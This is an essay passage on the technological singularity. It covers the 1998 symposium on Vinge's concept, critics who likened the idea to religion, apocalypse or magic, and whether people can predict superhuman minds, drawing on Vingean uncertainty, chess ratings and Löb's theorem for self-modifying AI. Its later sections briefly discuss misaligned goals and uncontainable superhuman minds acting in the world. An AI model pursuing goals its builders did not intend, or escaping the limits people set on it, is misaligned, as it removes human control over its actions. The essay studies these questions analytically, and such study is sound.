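Yudkowsky's piece was a contribution to a symposium that Robin Hanson ran by email and on the web. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that people had held thousands of conversations about the singularity but rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, including Good, Drexler, Dyson, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen sent comments, though none of those five did. Vinge replied to the comments, and anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September. Most of the thirteen took the idea seriously, so their worries about religion were not outsiders' mockery.

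David Brin, an American science fiction writer, placed Vinge in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism". For most of history, he wrote, people had hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century some had hoped to reach it through knowledge and skill. Marxists and Freudians expected that applying their theories would bring general happiness, eugenicists wanted to improve the human animal, and enthusiasts for nuclear power in the 1950s promised energy too cheap to meter. Brin noticed that such dreams often came with contempt for ordinary society and a belief in salvation outside it.

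His list is a useful warning, because clever people held each of these hopes and most of the hopes went unfulfilled. Yet Brin then said he thought a singularity was highly likely, since "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and he believed that only a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save us. That is a reason to want a singularity, but it does not make one more likely, and Brin had just spent several paragraphs describing people who confused the two.

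Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, wrote that the idea joined technological excitement to "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". Millenarians expect a sudden and total change that begins an age of bliss, and take their name from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. More thought an idea with such strong appeal needed especially critical examination, but he did not treat its resemblance to religion as proof that it was false. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because superhuman minds would still need money, experiments and other people's cooperation.

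Damien Broderick regretted that the forecast dates fell so close to those of the superstitious, and asked whether the hope might be a "cargo-cult delusion". In the usual account of cargo cults, Pacific islanders built imitation airstrips, without any of the industry behind real ones, so that planes would bring them goods as they had for foreign soldiers. His question was an early form of the complaint about magic. He answered that science promises to deliver in this world what religions had only preached about another. The islanders also expected real goods, so his answer depends on whether scientists can explain how they would produce what they promise.

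Broderick also passed on a warning from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher at the symposium. Sandberg thought the most dangerous version of the singularity was the one in which we become something beyond human, because it overwhelms people. He said many discussions of it stop at the claim that "we cannot predict anything" about the world afterwards, much as a believer ends a discussion with "It is the Will of God". He thought it also leads people to see the outcome as destiny and themselves as helpless. Hanson similarly reported that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what comes after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

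Others objected to particular parts of the idea. Damien Sullivan wrote that he had seen no support beyond religious faith for believing in minds whose thoughts we could never understand. Peter McCluskey objected to the word "singularity" because its mathematical overtones encourage "people with more apocalyptic tendencies" to expect a vertical jump. He proposed calling it "the transcendence" instead.

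Vinge liked that name, though he noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping logic and technology would lead to conclusions that "fit some kind of inner needs", and he thought any thinker who denied having a bias was at least deceiving himself. Yudkowsky's piece moved him strongly, which he took as a reason for caution. Yudkowsky claimed that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies have combined those two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that both claims are sometimes true, so people should check their scenarios against events as they happen.

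The open discussion did not go as Hanson had planned. By mid-September Vinge had reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. On 16 September Hanson conceded that he had been wrong to expect a focused discussion, because Vinge's concept was not specific enough to support one (Lorrey, 1998, *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*). Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, which is loose enough that readers could fill in their own hopes.

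### Kurzweil's new religion and the rapture of the nerds

Kurzweil openly discusses the comparison with religion in *The Singularity Is Near*. In a dialogue in the book, Bill Gates tells him that his optimism is almost a religious faith. Kurzweil answers that "we need a new religion", since a main role of the old ones was to rationalise death when nobody could do much about it. When Gates asks whether the new religion has a God, Kurzweil says "Not yet, but there will be", meaning the universe once it wakes up in his sixth epoch. In the same chapter he insists that accepting the singularity is a matter of understanding, not faith.

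He also arranged his life around the forecast. In 2005 he reported taking 250 supplement pills a day, along with weekly intravenous treatments, to survive until medicine could keep him alive indefinitely. His 2004 health guide, written with the physician Terry Grossman, was subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. In 2008 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University at a NASA research park in California, taking its name from Vinge's term for the end of the human era. The unaccredited school offered courses for graduates and executives on what fast-improving technologies could do for business and for the world's problems.

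People had been making fun of the idea well before this. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes a 1994 passage from the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* about an "illness" whose sufferers talk excitedly about the Singularity and call genetic engineering obsolete. The joke that lasted compared the Singularity to the Rapture, when many American evangelicals believe Christ will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The phrase "the Rapture for nerds" comes from Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, and Shalizi (1999) quoted it in a review of the book, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*.

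MacLeod, a Scottish writer, usually gets the credit for the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Doctorow and Stross (2004), in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)*, admit that they "nicked" the title of their book, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, from him. But in Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, an online discussion of the book, Stross reported that MacLeod said he had got the phrase from somewhere else. Stross could not remember where.

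The joke was gentler at first than many of its later users assumed. The narrator of MacLeod's novel mocks people who left their bodies to become machine minds, but they succeeded, and their descendants are powerful enough to frighten her. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and said going off to an AI heaven tomorrow would be kind of cool. The comics writer Warren Ellis was less friendly. A user in MetaFilter's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2010) quoted him as saying he could think of only one other science fiction writer who had invented a religion, L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology.

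By then, more serious critics had made three separate accusations at length, often in the same article: that belief in the singularity resembles belief in an apocalypse, that fear of death drives it, and that its advocates leave out the steps between today's technology and the result they predict.

### The shape of an apocalypse

Jaron Lanier, an American computer scientist who did early work on virtual reality, attacked the outlook in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He called it "cybernetic totalism", the belief that people, culture and nature are all best understood as kinds of computation. He described its adherents' expectation that computers would overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020, as an eschatology, a doctrine of how the world ends. In 2010 he told readers of the *New York Times* that they were seeing "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture". He worried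 most about its effect on living people, who he thought lower their own standards to make machines look clever.

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the singularity, with an introduction titled "Waiting for the Rapture". Vinge, Hanson and Horgan wrote for it. Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and told engineers to work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead. Kapor, who had bet against Kurzweil on the Turing test, had already called the idea "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people" and said that a religious impulse drove it.

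Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, made the most careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He set the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil beside ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and found the same elements in both:

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers rule the world | Slow, mortal bodies confine the mind |
| What ends it | God intervenes | Technological evolution reaches its next stage |
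| What follows | A heavenly kingdom | A world of machine intelligence that spreads through the cosmos |
| How people enter | In new, purified bodies | By merging with machines or copying their minds into them |

Geraci wanted to explain these books rather than refute them, and he argued that their promises help win prestige and money for research. The likeness is real but incomplete. Kurzweil's future has no last judgement. Nobody has to earn a place in it, and he expects machines to look after even those who refuse enhancement. Vinge fits the pattern less well, because he described a sudden end to the familiar world but promised no salvation.

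In his 2025 book, Becker describes the beliefs of several technology billionaires as an "ideology of technological salvation" that lets them present the growth of their companies as a moral duty and ignore every limit on it. He is criticizing what the belief does for powerful people, and his criticism could be fair even if some of the forecasts came true.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded an actual church, Way of the Future, to worship a godhead based on artificial intelligence. It never had many followers, and he had closed it by 2021.

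### The fear of death

The accusation about motive is that people dread dying, and the singularity offers a way out to those who no longer believe in heaven. A participant in the 2012 discussion with Doctorow and colleagues quoted Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, who had noticed that people who predict a very utopian future always expect it before they die.

Kurzweil, born in 1948, fits Kelly's rule neatly. He will be 81 in 2029, his date for longevity escape velocity, and 97 in 2045. His pills and his fifty boxes of his father's papers leave little doubt that death matters to him. But when the writer George Gilder described his views as a substitute faith for people who have lost their own, Kurzweil replied that he started out by trying to time his inventions. Both accounts may be true, since someone can start plotting chip prices for business reasons and later come to believe that the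 trend will bring something they badly want.

Kelly's rule can also be checked against other forecasters. In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI with the forecasters' life expectancies. They found no tendency to choose a date just before one's own death. Forecasters of all ages tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. This counts against the idea that forecasters in general choose their dates out of fear of death, though Kurzweil may still have done so. It also doesn't test Kelly's wider claim about utopias, because a forecast of human-level AI need not promise anyone a longer life.

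### The missing steps

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, gave the clearest version of the charge of magic. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he started from the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He imagined showing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton would see it play music, light up a room and do sums at enormous speed, but without knowing how it worked, he could not guess its limits. He might expect it to turn lead into gold, and would hardly suspect that it needed recharging.

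Brooks thinks that people who talk about distant AI are in Newton's position. If a technology is so far from anything we understand that we do not know its limits, nobody can refute a claim about what it will do. He calls such a claim "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument". But in the 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* issue he wrote that he is himself a machine and sees no reason in principle why people could not build an intelligent one.

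His practical test is to ask what a proposed technology could not do. Parts of Kurzweil's programme pass. His curve for computing power per dollar gives a number for every year, so it can be proved wrong, and the double exponential has predicted badly since 2005. His claims about superhuman medicine mostly do not pass. If a treatment is slow to appear, one can always reply that a cleverer machine would have found it, so no failure could count against the claims.

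Other critics have made the same point. The psychologist Steven Pinker told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Lanier had observed that programs grow slower and more bloated as processors get faster, so better hardware does not by itself produce better minds. Even Horgan, who spoke bluntly of religion, spent most of his 2008 article arguing that nobody could copy a mind into a computer without knowing the neural code, the rules by which patterns of electrical pulses in the brain become perceptions and memories. Neuroscientists do not know this code, and he brought in religion mainly to explain why intelligent people overlook that gap.

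In the *New Yorker* in 2021, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang criticised Good's argument by comparing it to the medieval philosopher Anselm's argument for the existence of God. Anselm defined God as the greatest being we can conceive, and argued that God must therefore exist, because a God who existed would be greater than one who did not. Good's argument begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine and soon arrives at an intelligence explosion. Chiang asked what would make each machine able to build a better one. The comparison is a little unfair, since Good did not claim that his definition proved such a machine would exist, but Chiang did identify the weak point in Good's argument.

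The critics' words roughly follow the difference between these accusations. Horgan, Lanier and Kapor say "religion" or "religious", and Geraci uses "apocalyptic" as a scholarly classification. Brooks says "magic", Pinker says "magically", and Broderick had worried about a cargo cult. "Magical thinking" summarizes Brooks's and Pinker's objections in these pieces well, but neither uses the phrase there.

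### What a resemblance is worth

Yudkowsky was tired of the religious comparison by 2007. In his essay on the three schools for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he added a "dreaded fourth meaning", Apocalyptism. He wrote that it arises when someone reads a blog post about a newspaper article, misses every actual argument, and concludes that some crazy nerds are expecting an unspecified huge nerd thing: "It's geek religion, man". His complaint is fair against people who mock a thesis they could not state, but it does not apply to Geraci or Brooks, who addressed what advocates had written. It is also a little odd coming from Yudkowsky, who himself wrote "Techno-Rapture".

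Yudkowsky had a better reply when Horgan asked him in 2016 why it was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. He said Horgan was trying to forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. Whether a self-improving AI would set off an intelligence explosion or fizzle out depends on facts about algorithms, which are the same whether or not the people waiting for the result are escapists. Yudkowsky compared Horgan's approach to disbelieving in closet goblins because such beliefs are childish. He said the right method is to look in the closet, or at least to ask what would be different today if there were nothing inside.

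The software developer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best defence of the comparison that same year, in his talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who predict the arrival of a UFO and have an answer to every objection. Most people would turn them away without refuting them, and would be right to do so. Nobody has time to examine every argument for the end of the world, so it makes sense to judge some of them by the people who make them.

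This is a reasonable rule for busy people, and its strength depends on how often true forecasts also resemble an apocalypse. If nine in ten false forecasts did but only three in ten true ones, the resemblance would lower an even chance of being true to one in four. But a correct forecast of minds far above our own would also describe beings with godlike abilities and an abrupt end to familiar life. The resemblance would then be likely whether the forecast was true or false, so it would be very weak evidence.

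In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), for example, atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, after which the survivors found a world state and enter an age of plenty. The story follows the full pattern of an apocalypse. Atomic bombs were built 31 years later, but no world state has formed. Readers could not have used the book's resemblance to Revelation to tell which prediction would come true.

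The accusation about fear of death has a limited use that Yudkowsky's reply doesn't allow for. People would want to live for centuries whether or not medicine could ever make it possible, so their wish is no evidence against the forecast. But for the same reason, their belief is weak evidence for it. Yudkowsky made this point to Horgan about Mormons who expect to feel a burning in the heart when they learn that their scripture is true. Someone who expects the feeling may well have it even if the scripture is false. Likewise, if many engineers would believe in the singularity regardless of the facts, a sceptic need not be impressed by their number.

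Only the accusation about missing steps can be settled by evidence about the singularity itself. Even if every advocate feared death and Kurzweil's epochs closely matched the Book of Revelation, machines might still learn to redesign themselves. A forecast made dispassionately could also be false. But if Brooks says that a step is missing, an advocate can describe the step, quantify it and let others test it. If nobody can do this after decades of trying, the critics' case becomes stronger.

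### The word falls out of favour and returns

The reputation of the word "singularity" made Good's argument awkward to discuss in universities. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that the idea's speculative flavour had kept academics away, and he restated the argument as premises and a conclusion so that they could attack it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom dropped the word. He wrote that it had too many meanings and had gathered "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations", most of them irrelevant to his subject. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he had also stopped using the word, because people had attached too many incompatible ideas to it.

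Yudkowsky's institute, which worried about superhuman machines, had by then changed its name. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and from 2006 it ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University, which was more hopeful about technology, and agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. It gave the sale as the reason, though it may also have been glad to lose the old associations.

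Researchers increasingly spoke of "superintelligence" and of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They were often the same people who had talked about the singularity. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, for example, met Peter Thiel, an early investor in their company DeepMind, through the Singularity Summit of 2010. But the new terms changed the discussion, because they name a kind of machine rather than a turning point in history. People can ask whether such a machine exists, or how to control it, without deciding whether the human era is about to end.

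Some leaders of AI companies have themselves worried about the religious tone. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that he disliked hearing executives talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and that he thought it dangerous to see practical goals "in essentially religious terms". He rejected the view, which he called "the Singularity", that AI would transform the world within seconds or days. He still expected AI to bring fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology within five to ten years. His forecast is close to Kurzweil's, though he took more care to say what would slow progress down, such as clinical trials and experiments that need time.

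The word "singularity" then came back into use. Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, by declaring that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He argued that the change felt much less strange than people had expected, because each wonder soon becomes routine. Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity", and by July Altman was also saying that we were in it.

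Vinge used the horizon to mean the point past which we cannot see, but Altman says we have crossed it and still predicts what comes next: systems with novel insights in 2026, useful robots in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. These predictions are closer to Kurzweil's, and like his dates they can turn out wrong. The claim that we have crossed the horizon is much harder to test. In physics, someone who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special on crossing its event horizon, so the normal feel of life today is not evidence for or against Altman's claim. Both Altman and Musk also sell the technology they were describing.

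## Whether anything can be predicted beyond superhuman intelligence

Vinge made a strong claim, that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, and a weaker one, that people can know much less about it. If the strong claim is true, Kurzweil's account of daily life after the singularity is worthless, and so are Altman's forecasts from beyond what he calls the event horizon. If only the weaker claim is true, both men can still guess, but they have good reason to be less confident.

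Vinge's premises support only the weaker claim, that people cannot model from their own level what strongly superhuman minds will think. To conclude that people can know nothing about the results, he would also have to show that nobody can foresee an outcome without understanding the thoughts behind it, and that is often false. A dog cannot understand its owner's reasons for going to work, but it can tell when the owner is about to leave. Vinge's premise that superhuman minds will speed up progress is also a prediction about the period he called unknowable.

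Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email discussion of September 1998, made a similar point about insects. A butterfly does not understand people, but it avoids large animals, and this crude model helps it escape people who would try to catch it. Finney concluded that people might predict simple aspects of superhuman behaviour without understanding the thought behind them. The analogy offers limited comfort, though, because the butterfly's model does not cover dangers such as pesticides.

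### The objections of 1998

Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever match human beings, but in his replies to Hanson's symposium he noticed that its commenters more often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Hanson criticized Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, which Vinge had called permanently clueless about our world. He argued that it assumes all creatures can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence and that none can understand anything far above it. Hanson thought this ignored what scientists had learned about minds. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem to lack any capacity for abstract thought, which people have. He wrote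 that even some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything a person explains in enough detail.

Hanson added that groups of people already understand things that no single member does, so the limits of one brain are not the limits of humanity. He also argued that Vinge had himself used present-day concepts of mind to work out how strange future minds might be, with selves that copy and merge, so those concepts were evidently of some use beyond the "opaque wall". Hanson thought the view of the future instead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

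This is a good answer to the goldfish comparison, but it shows more about understanding than about forecasting. A student today can learn general relativity in a year or two, yet nobody in 1850 could have predicted it. If superhuman minds invent new concepts and explain them to us, we may well understand them, but a forecaster needs them beforehand. Hanson saw little reason to think people could not develop such concepts themselves, but even if he is right, they may not do so in time to help a forecaster.

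Damien Sullivan took the argument about general systems further. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory, and Sullivan thought that many people could act as universal computers. A superhuman mind would then differ from a human one as a Pentium processor differs from the older, slower 8086, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He proposed what he called a very vague thesis, that undamaged people and other sentient beings all "share the same area of comprehensibility". A new superhuman mind might find everything we know obvious and quickly discover much more, but a broad-minded person with enough time could follow it.

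In a July 1998 exchange on the Extropians' list, Sullivan called "magical" superintelligence a bit incoherent. He complained that its believers used the theory of computation to argue that a machine could think, then assumed that the machine would do something beyond computation.

A reader of Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained many of his ideas about AI, raised the same point about chess. Commenting on *Vinge's Principle*, the reader asked whether we could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by running all its computations by hand. We could in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than 1,100 years to predict one move.

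A contributor to another discussion on the list accepted that detailed understanding might come too late to be useful, just as an old processor might take so long to crack a code that its daily key had already changed. Sullivan may therefore be right that we could in principle understand any superhuman idea, but this would help more in explaining the singularity afterward than in predicting it.

Nick Bostrom objected to the strong claim's effect on people who believe it. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can tell which present actions would help it turn out well, so nobody has a reason to try. This consequence does not make the claim false, but it is a problem for anyone who makes the claim and also gives advice, as Vinge did when he recommended intelligence amplification.

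Bostrom also argued for predictability. People will either build the superhuman minds or become them, so people can influence what those minds value. With advanced technology, such minds could then make the world fit their values. He expected that only a fairly small number of values would be plausible, each with some state of the world that satisfies it best. Once history was on one of these "tracks", it would follow it to the end.

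He did not expect a machine to outgrow its values. He thought the urge to rebel and choose a worthier purpose was at most a feature of human psychology, not something that any sufficiently clever being would have. A machine could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, though it is hard to see why anyone would build such a machine.

The argument works only if builders can give a machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail, but thought this would take a serious mistake. Yudkowsky's later view that outcomes are "not good by default" implies that we should expect such failures unless someone works hard to prevent them. If he is right, knowing what the builders want is much less help in predicting the result.

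Even if we knew, for example, that superhuman minds wanted as much pleasure as possible in the universe, we would not know what arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or what it would be like to feel it. Bostrom accepted that such minds could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he thought we could still predict much of their behaviour.

Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had suggested that we see no alien civilisations because they are too strange to interact with. If Bostrom is right, an old enough civilisation nearby should have reached us already. We have seen no sign of one, so either none arose close enough and early enough, or superintelligences do not always spread.

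Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that forecasters don't need certainty, only grounds for giving some futures a higher probability than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody knew who would win, but the evidence justified a very high probability that Clinton would beat Dole. The strong claim that nothing can be predicted beyond superhuman intelligence therefore fails if we can rule out even a few futures.

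Nielsen proposed using physics and the theory of computation to rule out some future technologies. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one back in time, which is a good reason to think that no mind will ever do it. In 1982 two groups of researchers, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, found that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. People may therefore discover more limits on future technology by working out the consequences of theories they already have.

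Nielsen's example from computing was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. If the description numbers the components with 100 binary digits, the circuit can have 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. Theorists have proved that no method for ordinary computers solves every case efficiently. Nielsen wrote that the same is true of quantum computers, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. With known methods, each extra digit can double the work, so a computer a billion times as powerful could handle only about thirty more digits.

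Chaos also limits prediction. AI Impacts calculated that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it bounces off a disk. After twelve bounces it has grown about 244 million times, enough to turn an error the width of an atom into one the width of a disk. No mind could predict the ball's path beyond that point. But a mind that controlled the flippers could still keep the ball in play, so a limit on prediction need not limit control equally.

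Nielsen's method rules out some things that superhuman minds might do, but leaves an enormous range of possibilities. He was not sure that people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, since these are hard to forecast even now. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity people could attain any goal they can state and objectively measure, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions.

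### Vinge's milder claim

Vinge replied to Hanson's argument about abstraction that he had no "killer argument" against it, only intuitions. He distinguished the strong form of his claim from a mild form, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. He considered the mild form very credible, and his intuition still favoured the strong one.

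But over the previous five or ten years he had come to take a "more level-headed view" seriously. Consciousness is probably a small part of what happens in a human mind, and a superhuman mind might have a similar structure. Something not much deeper than a person would make the decisions, while a vast unconscious organisation beneath it collected and compared information. Such a creature would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, so we might understand what it was trying to do without understanding how it got its ideas.

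On 7 September, Hanson wrote that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge for some reason still liked the word. Hanson had little objection to "qualitatively less understandable", and he accepted that later minds might think in radically different ways. He then turned to how fast the change would come.

Their agreement left the symposium with little to argue about. Hanson had wanted Vinge to defend his claims or, failing that, a consensus that Vinge had not supported them with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy and that someone else's analysis should count too. In a passage Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky also said he thought Vinge's view was correct, but that people could not debate it until it had a specific model with assumptions they could challenge.

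Vinge then wrote that his milder claim did not restrict what the post-human world would be like. When Hanson gave up on a focused debate, he complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come and how fast things would then change, but did not include them in his concept and was unwilling to defend them.

Vinge retreated to a claim that is very probably true if superhuman minds appear. That claim does not excuse his admirers from thinking about what comes next, and he told them that such thinking would be "a matter of life and death" in a soft takeoff.

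Vinge's milder claim no longer clearly distinguished the singularity from ordinary history. The contributor who compared understanding to cracking an old code also pointed out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. Alexander Chislenko, another symposium commenter, argued that nobody has a good model of how modern civilisation develops, so for most people the unpredictable point has already arrived. Vinge answered with the word "qualitatively", but he did not name the kinds of forecast that work today and would fail after the singularity, so his milder claim is hard to test.

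Michael Lorrey argued on the mailing list that the singularity would always lie in the future, because people who improve their minds can see further ahead, and the limit of their foresight recedes as they approach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would experience the singularity as a horizon. He kept his own term because he expected a change about as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and because "horizon" suggests that the same person comes out on the other side. As an example, he said that a child could be called an enhanced embryo, but that this description misses how much has changed.

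Lorrey and Vinge were describing different observers on this point. The limit of prediction depends on the forecaster, and Vinge's warning applied to people who stay as they are.

### Predicting the result without the moves

As a young writer, Vinge submitted a story about a superhuman mind to the science fiction editor John Campbell. *Vingean uncertainty* reprints a passage from one of Vinge's books in which he recalls that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who is not a chess master cannot invent a master's moves, but he can believably write that his character won the game.

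Yudkowsky based his later answer to Vinge on this difference. In 1998, when asked what life would be like after the singularity, he had replied "Mu", a Zen term for rejecting a question. His October 2008 essay *Expected Creative Surprises* took a more useful approach, which he developed on Arbital under the name "Vingean uncertainty". He argued that when a mind is better than ours at something, we become less able to predict its actions but more confident about where they will lead.

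Chess ratings allow us to put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, a player with a rating advantage of D points has an expected score per game of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a 400-point advantage, the power of ten is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Rating advantage | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score |
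|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The weaker player can therefore forecast the result of a match very well, but he cannot predict the stronger player's moves. If he could always tell what the stronger player would do in a given position, he could play those moves himself and score about 0.50, but he scores only 0.01. Even if he guessed each move correctly half the time, he would predict all the stronger player's moves in a forty-move game only about once in a trillion games.

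Arbital calls the limit on predicting a smarter player's exact moves "Vinge's Principle" and restricts it to fields too complicated for perfect play. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where a child who has learned the game can play as well as any superhuman mind. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety research.

Someone playing Deep Blue can be sure it will win without knowing which moves it will make. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. If Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%. You then have the same expectations about both programs' next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

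If Deep Blue makes a move you thought was bad, you have probably missed something, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder. The probabilities you assign to individual moves leave out your belief that Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out which moves those are, but a human player has to rely on that general belief.

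That belief depends on knowing the program's goal. When a mind is very capable, being wrong about its goal matters far more than misjudging its strength. Suppose a player has an 800-point rating advantage, but you are only 50% sure that he wants to win, and otherwise he will lose on purpose. His expected score falls from 0.99 to about 0.50, so his rating no longer helps you predict the result. If you are 90% sure that he wants to win, his expected score is about 0.89.

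Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves. Engineers who train a machine on examples, without writing out its goal, have less reason to be sure what that goal is. Any forecast of what superhuman minds will do therefore has to rely mostly on Bostrom's argument about the builders' values.

A forecaster also has to know the limits on what a mind can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A superhuman mind acting in the world has no such limit. The chess example also doesn't help much when two superhuman minds of similar strength want opposite things, because their expected scores are then close to 0.50.

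*Vingean uncertainty* suggests that we could recognise what parts of a superhuman mind's work do without knowing its goal. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for. Energy is useful for many purposes, so we might expect superhuman minds to collect it whatever their goals are. This is plausible, but inferring the purpose of a cable we can see is easier than predicting what a mind that doesn't yet exist will build.

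### Trusting a mind one cannot predict

A machine that designs a more intelligent successor faces the same problem as Deep Blue's programmers. It has to decide whether to switch the successor on without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) asks how the first machine could reason reliably about later versions far more intelligent than itself.

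It can't check the successor's actions one by one, so it needs a general statement, such as "whatever action the successor takes, that action will serve the goal". People already prove such statements about simple programs. For example, a programmer may be able to prove that a program never deletes a file outside one folder, without knowing which files in that folder it will delete.

The difficulty comes when the successor acts on proofs of its own. Trusting it would mean believing that whatever it proves is true. But Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* notes that an agent cannot formally trust even its own reasoning in this way. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can already prove S. A machine that trusted its own proofs about every statement could therefore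 prove every statement, including the false ones.

In the simplest version of the theory, a machine can prove that a successor's reasoning is reliable only if the successor uses a weaker logical system than the machine's own, which is the opposite of what self-improvement requires. Researchers have looked for ways around this, such as reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs.

Programmers can avoid part of the problem by trying to guarantee only some of a program's properties. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin proposed that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even while it rewrites itself. Such a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify, and it would not show that the program's goal was good.

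### What people can and cannot foresee

People can predict these things with some confidence, even about minds far beyond their own:

- No mind will send signals faster than light or copy unknown quantum states, unless present physics is wrong.
- Some computations will stay out of reach, and chaotic systems will remain unpredictable beyond a certain point.
- A mind much stronger than its rivals will probably achieve its goal, if people know the goal and the rules that limit what it can do.

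They cannot predict these:

- the particular actions by which such a mind will succeed, in any field too complicated for perfect play
- the content of its discoveries, since anyone who could state a discovery in advance would already have made it
- what it will be like to be such a mind

These remain in dispute:

- whether some superhuman ideas would be beyond a person who had unlimited time and a patient teacher, as Vinge suspected and Hanson and Sullivan doubted
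- whether the builders' values will settle what superhuman minds want
- whether minds with unknown goals will all gather energy and spread through space
- how much of present-day economics would still apply, since Bostrom expected competing superhuman minds to be partly predictable from economic rationality, while Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future institutions

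## Whether the historical curves amount to a law

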